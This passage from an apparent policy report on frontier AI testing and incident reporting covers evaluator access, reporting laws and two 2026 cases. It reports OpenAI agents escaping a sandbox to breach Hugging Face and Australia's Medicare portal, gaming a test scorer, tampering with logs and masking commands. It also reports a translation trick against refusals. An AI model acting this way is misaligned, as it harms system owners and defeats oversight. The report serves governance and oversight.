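Public funding does not completely remove commercial ties. HM Treasury's October announcement included a new biosecurity lab, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits do not go to AISI, but they give the government that employs AISI's testers a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies whose models AISI tests.

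All three arrangements have a weakness in who can end them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

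METR's record is some evidence against the worry about social ties. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February argument, and in November it disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. But both times METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells the company that a model is too dangerous to use. Gyges's point about revocable access would matter most then. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners answer to a public authority and the banks cannot remove them.

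The right to publish is less useful when the company controls the evidence. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but an embarrassing fact could still stay secret.

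The restriction on Transluce is harder to work around. Transluce can examine an internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones, so the public would not learn from its report of anything alarming it found in the unreleased model. The published results therefore exclude the period when a model is internal-only, which is when Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise.

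Companies have serious reasons to limit what they share. Anthropic argues that some information would help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since the report concerned how AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and a detailed account might help rivals speed up theirs. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, as any organisation with valuable secrets would.

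But these reasons justify keeping the evidence from the public and competitors more than keeping it from everyone. Someone with a duty of confidence and the authority to act could read all of it. OpenAI has accepted part of this idea. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disagreements over access to that committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. If a public regulator had the same right to see unredacted findings, outsiders would have a better reason to trust a heavily redacted report.

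Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody else can repeat the METR employees' work if those six are the only outsiders who can see the evidence.

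### Sharing the work between countries

Governments can save effort by testing together. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, checked whether it invented facts not in a given text, and compared its performance across languages. The institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results. Two countries can get different scores on what looks like the same test if one words the instructions differently or runs a compressed copy of the model.

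A later exercise tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Human reviewers and AI models both graded the answers, and the reliability of the AI graders varied too. A country that automates its grading therefore needs people who speak the language to check a sample.

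These exercises mainly help the institutes improve and align their methods. Joint work is easiest to arrange on open-weight models, because every participant can run the same model. For a closed model, each institute would need the developer's permission or legal authority to test it, and the developer might not want to give several governments a version without safeguards.

### Countries with no tester of their own

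Most countries will not build a testing institute the size of Britain's. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, which Dias wrote for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examines the position of these countries, partly through interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. The paper uses "assurance" to mean assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, which covers far more than testing for dangerous capabilities.

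One obstacle is access to computing power. About 75 percent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, are in the United States and 15 percent are in China, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI, and local researchers cannot necessarily use them. Access to a closed model through its developer's interface can cost thousands of dollars. AISI can easily afford this, but a university team with no grant may not be able to.

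Fewer than 20 percent of people speak English, but developers and testers do most of their assessments in it. India accounts for 16 percent of ChatGPT's visitors, the second-largest share of any country, and Brazil ranks third. Adapting a test for other countries takes more than translation. Dias gives the example of a standard test for social bias that covers race, religion and disability but omits caste, a common ground for discrimination in India. To adapt it, Indian researchers checked every question template by hand and had people review the templates for relevance. They then translated the templates into seven languages, verified the automated translations and developed new measures before they could start testing.

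A country without its own testers can rely on some foreign test results more safely than others. Findings about dangerous capabilities usually apply across borders. A model that can take over a weakly defended company network in Britain can probably do so in Kenya if the software is similar. Findings about safeguards are less transferable, partly because safeguards may not work equally well in every language. Clare recalled that users could once get round a refusal by translating a request into Swahili and the answer back. He said this no longer works, but a regulator in East Africa would still want a recent test in Swahili before relying on an English one.

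A regulator using another country's test result needs the same details as any reader of a test report, including the model version and the token budget. It also needs a promise that it will be told when the developer changes the model. For a closed model, the testing institute may need the developer's consent to share any of this. Countries tolerate different levels of risk, so the country using the result still has to decide which score is unacceptable.

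It should also be able to check some of the work, which need not cost much. If the testers graded one in ten transcripts wrongly, a reviewer who read 30 transcripts chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one mistake. Two or three trained people could do this for several models a year without a large computing budget. They would find grading errors and obvious faults in the set-up, but not an ability that the original testers failed to draw out. To find that, they would need to run the model themselves. Dias suggests that several developing countries could pool their resources to afford this, or work in partnership with a richer one.

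## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Testers mostly find the failures they think to look for, so regulators have to learn about the rest from incident reports. Often only the developer knows enough to write one. Developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them, which *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls "detection asymmetry". Legislators therefore have to specify what companies must disclose.

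### The choices in a reporting rule

The most important choice is whether to require a report only after harm occurs or as soon as there is danger. Harm is easier to establish, since few people will dispute that someone died or that a hospital lost power. But if someone steals a model's parameters, the time to act is right after the theft, and the developer may never learn how the thief used them. A rule that covers near misses brings in information earlier, but someone has to judge how close an event came to causing harm. The EU's Code of Practice leaves most of that judgement to the developer. South Korea's guidance for financial companies asks for a report as soon as a company thinks a systemic AI incident may occur, although Schwab and colleagues note that the guidance is voluntary.

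Legislators must also decide whether the reporting duty covers internal use. Product rules usually apply only once a product is on the market. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this is too late for frontier AI, because developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards. California partly addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But these summaries describe risks, so the state could still not learn about a particular event.

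Some harms become serious only when they add up. If a chatbot gives slightly harmful advice to 100,000 people, a regulator who looks at one conversation at a time will find nothing worth reporting.

Reporting deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They usually run from when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

Finally, the rule has to say who should receive the report. In 2026, OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. A named office with staff on duty would at least have removed any doubt about where to send the message.

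### What current rules require

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office |
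| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": harm from stolen or altered parameters, from a catastrophic risk or from loss of control, or certain deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities |
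| China, generative AI measures and cybersecurity rules | Illegal content that a provider discovers; larger cybersecurity incidents | No fixed period for content; four hours or less for most cybersecurity reports | The relevant authorities |
| OECD common reporting framework (voluntary) | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None | None |

The EU deadlines come from the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Article 73 of the Act sets limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55, which covers frontier models, sets no specific number of days. For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice sets deadlines for these models and adds the five-day limit. It also provides for updates to unresolved reports at least every four weeks.

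Secondary accounts of SB 53 disagree about when the theft of a model's parameters (also called weights) must be reported. Gomez and colleagues write that a theft counts if it causes death, bodily injury or property damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the definition as covering only "death or bodily injury". Sidhu and colleagues have the wording that governs reports to the state, from California's Business and Professions Code. The accounts probably differ because Gomez and colleagues cite section 1107, which is part of the act's whistleblower provisions in the Labor Code. Under either wording, a developer whose best model is stolen has no duty to report the theft until it causes death, injury or, under the broader wording, property damage.

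In California, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that must be reported even if it causes no harm. It counts only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a channel that the California Legislature told the emergency office to create.

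According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to stop illegal content, correct the model and report the matter. The measures were designed for public-facing services, so they are poorly suited to cases where a company discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

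The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a framework that gives governments a common definition of an incident and a common way to describe one, so that they can compare records. Its definition, like the EU's legal definition, requires actual harm. The OECD cannot order companies to report incidents.

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report these events. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process.

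### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of two models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. Agents built on these models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises later findings by OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also tampered with the records of their own actions.

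The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July.

If all three deadlines had applied, counting from 20 July, reports would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, 25 July under the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI's announcement came before all three dates. But the agents had been at work for 12 days before any of these periods could begin. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that delay, but better monitoring might have, and OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals.

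California's three harm-based triggers clearly did not apply, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was small. In July, Arnold and Llerena therefore considered whether the breach met the deception trigger. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, but public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so it arguably did not fall under the exception for tests that provoke deception. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was far from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss.

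The finding about altered records, published on 26 August, makes deception easier to argue but does little to show that the breach met the condition on catastrophic risk. California had already given its view on 10 August, when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general still sued OpenAI over the breach in November, alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products are.

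OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, partly because of the harm requirement. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death, infrastructure failure or serious property damage, and arguably violated no fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

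Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The German think tank cep, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads Article 2(8) as excluding research and testing before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that even a model its developer never releases may fall under the act. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The text does not rule out the odd result that a company would lose the exemption by planning a real-world test but keep it by causing one accidentally.

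While the law is unclear, each company decides which incidents to report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that OpenAI filed the report after its agents hijacked the wiki, although nobody had shown measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

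Older laws sometimes cover incidents that AI laws miss. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that a personal data breach is reportable under British and EU data-protection law even when no human carried out the attack. But that duty falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which may know little about the model responsible. Most of the reported AI break-ins also exposed no personal data.

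### Ten incidents put through a test

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from older rules in health, finance and other fields, and arranged them as a flowchart. It asks:

1. whether AI was a cause;
2. whether existing law excludes the subject, as it often does for military uses;
3. whether the event needs immediate escalation, because a model helped with weapons of mass destruction, someone stole its parameters or the developer lost control of it;
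4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm occurred, and how severe it was on a five-level scale;
6. whether containing it takes international coordination;
7. whether it did irreversible harm across borders;
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

An incident can lead to one of three decisions. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should get information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

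| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Grok users created sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when added together |
| Researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for agents | Alert | Little harm, but a near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when added together |
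| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A sign of wider risk without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Reported Israeli use of AI to identify military targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not part of the cause |
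| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | A cross-border pattern with irreversible effects |
| Pro-Kremlin websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A cross-border pattern with irreversible effects |

The flowchart worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a role. The ricin case shows a drawback of considering causation first. When police uncover a suspected poison plot, nobody may yet know whether a chatbot helped, and a regulator might want a report to find out.

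The two cases of accumulated harm were also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Escalation for severity requires a score of level 4, but each case scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none. They qualified for escalation because the team assessed the incidents as a group, which took some judgement. Since the same team wrote the criteria, picked the incidents and scored them, the exercise is better evidence of how a rule can fail than of how often existing laws fail.

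Gomez and colleagues trace the failures to four features of current rules. One is that the rules wait for confirmed harm, even though the danger appears earlier. The World Health Organization avoids this with a short list of diseases, including smallpox and SARS, that countries must report regardless of the number of cases. An equivalent list for AI would include events such as the theft of a model's parameters. Gomez and colleagues argue for automatic reporting where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result.

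Judging each incident alone can also understate the harm from repeated incidents. At its peak, the Grok episode produced about 6,700 images an hour, each of which might have scored only 2 or 3 for severity. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's rulebook for computer failures in finance, handles repetition better because it requires firms to add up related incidents that share a root cause. Suppose one software fault causes six outages at a bank, each affecting a different 2 percent of its clients. Each outage falls well below DORA's threshold of 10 percent of clients, but together they affect 12 percent. SB 53 has no such provision, and the AI Act has no working method for finding patterns.

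The third problem is that developers cannot apply some thresholds in practice. To recognise a breach of fundamental-rights law, an engineer would need a list of every relevant obligation and a way to detect violations in the company's data. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the vague terms in the EU definition. California's figures are clear but extremely high. DORA takes a middle course, with several measurable thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a loss above €100,000.

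Finally, all these rules apply to events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This harm has no single date that could trigger a report. If regulators treated it as reportable, they would receive reports constantly, and if they didn't, they would receive none. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and requiring a report when it rises abnormally. With the same number of users, an increase from 0.07 to 0.10 percent would mean about 210,000 more people a week. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, because they currently use different categories.

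### Where no duty exists

Outside the jurisdictions in the first table, the usual problem is that no rule exists. Schwab and colleagues collected 105 records on serious incident reporting from their twenty middle-power jurisdictions. Only 27 describe provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting. For the other 78, the researchers looked for a provision and confirmed that there was none. One jurisdiction can account for several of these absences, and eight of the twenty have no reporting provision at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

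Many of the 27 provisions are incomplete. A workable reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Nineteen have no stated consequence, and only three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are EU law, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours. Even Article 55 of the AI Act carries fines but has no fixed deadline.

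Some governments use existing channels for reporting AI incidents. India routes some of them through its national cyber-emergency team, with a six-hour deadline. This avoids creating a new office, and companies already know the procedure. But an AI incident that involves no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment may not trigger the older rules. Schwab and colleagues also found that none of the twenty jurisdictions has a body responsible for combining reports from different developers, so a failure shared by four companies' models might appear only as four separate reports.

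Schwab also co-wrote the stress test, and Gomez helped design the mapping's codebook, so the two studies support each other less than studies by independent teams would. But anyone can check a claim that no law exists, and local experts helped verify the findings for their jurisdictions.

### What public databases can count

Without official figures, researchers often use public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It accepts submissions from the public and includes alleged harm and near misses. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news reports and uses the OECD's narrower definition, so the two databases count different things.

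Researchers can use these databases to show that a type of failure has happened and to find similar cases, but not to measure how common it is. An increase in entries may reflect more failures, more people using AI or more journalists writing about it. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also need to know how often people used the systems, and usually only the developers have those figures.

It is unclear what counts as one incident, a question Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. The Russian influence campaigns in the stress test have four entries in the AI Incident Database, while the many Grok images share one. AISI's July report described nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs, which a database could record as one, ten or nineteen incidents.

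Events inside companies are the largest gap. A database that relies on news and public submissions could not have recorded the Hugging Face breach before 16 July, or linked it to OpenAI before 21 July. Companies also miss some incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud-based generative AI services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

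### How wide the trigger should be

One argument for a narrow trigger is that a broad one could produce more reports than regulators can handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Near misses could be far more numerous than those incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins. A reporting rule that flagged one in a million of them would have produced 481 reports, and an office with a few analysts could miss the important one.

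Arnold and Llerena reply that broad reporting criteria are manageable if reporting takes little work. Companies could report most events periodically, in anonymous or combined form, and report only the most severe ones immediately. Governments can also avoid asking for the same report twice. For example, the California Legislature allowed the emergency office to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's.

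Companies also worry that a report will become evidence against them, and California's lawsuit makes that fear reasonable. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends piloting this protection and requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. India's guidelines include plans for a national incident database with no threat of penalty for reporting. The protection needs limits, or a negligent company could escape responsibility by reporting promptly. A government could bar the use of the report itself as evidence and still act on what it learns from other sources.

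The third objection is that early reports are often wrong. OpenAI waited to tell Australia until it had finished its own investigation, and later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. A short first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's Code, deals with most of this problem. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, separates formal incident reports from voluntary briefings in which a developer can share preliminary findings with officials. These briefings are useful for uncertain information, but the developer chooses what to mention.

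There is little evidence so far that frontier AI reports are causing overload, because the reporting triggers are so narrow. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout has clearly met the state-law definition. Companies, victims, outside researchers and government testers made the breakouts of 2026 public. That record supports adding at least three events to the list of reportable incidents, even when nobody is hurt: theft of a model's parameters, a model's escape from a test environment, and unauthorised access to someone else's systems. These events are serious enough to justify a short notice, and a developer can recognise them without proving deception or estimating catastrophic risk. OpenAI opposed California's earlier and broader safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but it now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the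 AI law it once fought*.

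## Investigating an incident and warning other countries

Even a broad reporting rule is only one part of handling an incident. Someone must first notice the event. The developer must then keep the records that explain it and tell the people affected, and an investigator must find out why it happened, share the lesson and check the repair. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the best-documented AI incident to cross a border, because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November 2026.

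### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was supposed to use published statistics, had difficulty finding them and then acted without authorisation.

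The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. The dates below are in Australian time, and most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the messages released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
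|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies have heard | 92 |
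| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises | 102 |

The email came 83 days after the agent broke in, by either country's dates. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) gives 84 days, apparently because it counts from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

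### Why the warning took so long

For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Its staff found out only because the Hugging Face breach in July had prompted them to search billions of old training and test runs. Australia did not know for another 29 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned it was better to send partial information.

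A legal deadline would have shortened only the second delay. A 72-hour limit running from 12 August would have required OpenAI to send its email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. As with the Hugging Face breach, shortening the first delay would have required better monitoring. A regulator could require developers to check training and test runs as they happen, or at least to search old ones regularly. The regulator could not have relied on the victim to report the breach, since Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

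Australia then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff noticed the email in a daily sweep almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

The email's wording may have contributed. It described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's technical staff treated it as one, confirming the weakness and working to fix it. That was a reasonable response to a website flaw, but ministers also needed to know that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system on its own initiative.

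The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later reviewed the episode. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but also criticises the government. Australia had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of event, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

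### What each side says the agent reached

Both sides say they have no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. They initially disagreed about the rest, and OpenAI's account changed.

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It said it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys). On 24 September, Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's public account that day mentioned aggregate statistics and internal file names but did not confirm this. However, OpenAI had already told Services Australia about the test file. By the end of the month, the actions on OpenAI's published list included running commands, writing files and retrieving credentials.

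The correction about credentials matters most. Someone with a password may be able to return after engineers have fixed the original vulnerability, and an agency that relied on the first email would have had less reason to change its passwords. A reporting rule should therefore require the developer to correct its notice as soon as it learns more, and to send the correction to everyone who received the original.

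The agents had also visited other Australian sites. At a Victorian health agency, they used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, though it is unclear whether these should have been accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained configuration data and logs through a public mapping tool. By October, OpenAI had confirmed access to data on at least five federal and state sites. Only the Medicare case clearly involved a break-in, so the number of affected sites is a poor measure of how serious the episode was.

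### What has changed since

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We also should have handled our response better." OpenAI says it has added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

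The Australian government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It released the full review later. Much of the wording is tentative. The third recommendation, for example, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Ministers have gone further in public, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator, compulsory rapid notification of incidents and independent checks of models by the AI Safety Institute. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, a developer in OpenAI's position would have no new AI-specific duty to report an incident sooner.

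### Keeping the evidence

OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare breach because it still had the records. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no records of the breach to find on 12 August. The victim, Services Australia, also needed old records, because checking OpenAI's account against its own required server logs at least 83 days old.

Besides a transcript of what the agent wrote, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, its network traffic, any alerts from monitoring software and a copy of the exact model version to rerun the task. The agent must not be able to alter these records. In the Hugging Face breach, agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another.

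Reviewing data probably costs more than storing it. OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing that much data would cost about $1 million a month, compared with about $15 million for the review. The review has found a great deal, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

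### An outside inquiry on the company's terms

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, to examine what its agents had done. Three researchers spent six days on site. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a post by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July, the week the company had defined as in scope.

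The agreement let the researchers study the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of the company's investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

Those exclusions are the main argument against the inquiry, because a regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume testing would want answers to the questions the agreement left out. The choice of week also matters because, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of the company's infrastructure continued after 13 July. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says that voluntary investigations like this one have produced concrete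 lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open. No law required the inquiry, so OpenAI could have refused it.

The inquiry still established facts that outsiders would otherwise have had to take on trust. The researchers read the agents' reasoning to learn why so many had joined the attack, and found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding favours OpenAI, and few people would have believed it from the company alone. The researchers took no payment and published the limits of their inquiry, so readers can tell which questions remain unanswered.

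Australia's review also had an independence problem. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists Services Australia among the bodies that would help carry out the review, which had to judge the government's response, including that agency's. The agency's knowledge was useful, but an investigator from outside government would have had less reason to judge it leniently.

Independent investigation also requires skilled people. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked the government to set capability requirements for those who investigate serious AI incidents. Without skilled staff, a public investigator would have to rely on the developer to interpret the developer's own logs.

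### GovAI's seven recommendations

A September 2026 GovAI policy brief recommends changes to reporting rules in California, other American states and the EU. The right-hand column of the table applies those recommendations to the year's two best-known cases.

| Recommendation | Bearing on the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The Medicare breach exposed no known patient records, so a rule that waits for serious harm could miss it |
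| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Both breaches began in OpenAI's own training or testing |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI would no longer choose whether an inquiry takes place |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Neither victim identified OpenAI on its own |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI needed records almost two months old to find the Medicare breach |
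| Pilot legal protection for candid, early reports | OpenAI waited 29 days to gather facts |
| Require repair plans, follow-up checks and shared lessons | OpenAI has announced repairs, but Australia has no AI-specific power to inspect them |

Tracing agents is technically the hardest of these. A developer could give every agent a signed identifier to show to the websites it visits, but an agent trying to get round a restriction might drop it. Routing all agent traffic through a gateway that the agent cannot alter, and keeping the gateway's logs, would be more reliable. A website owner could then give the developer a time and an address and ask whether the visitor was one of its agents. This would work only for agents inside the developer's network, not for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

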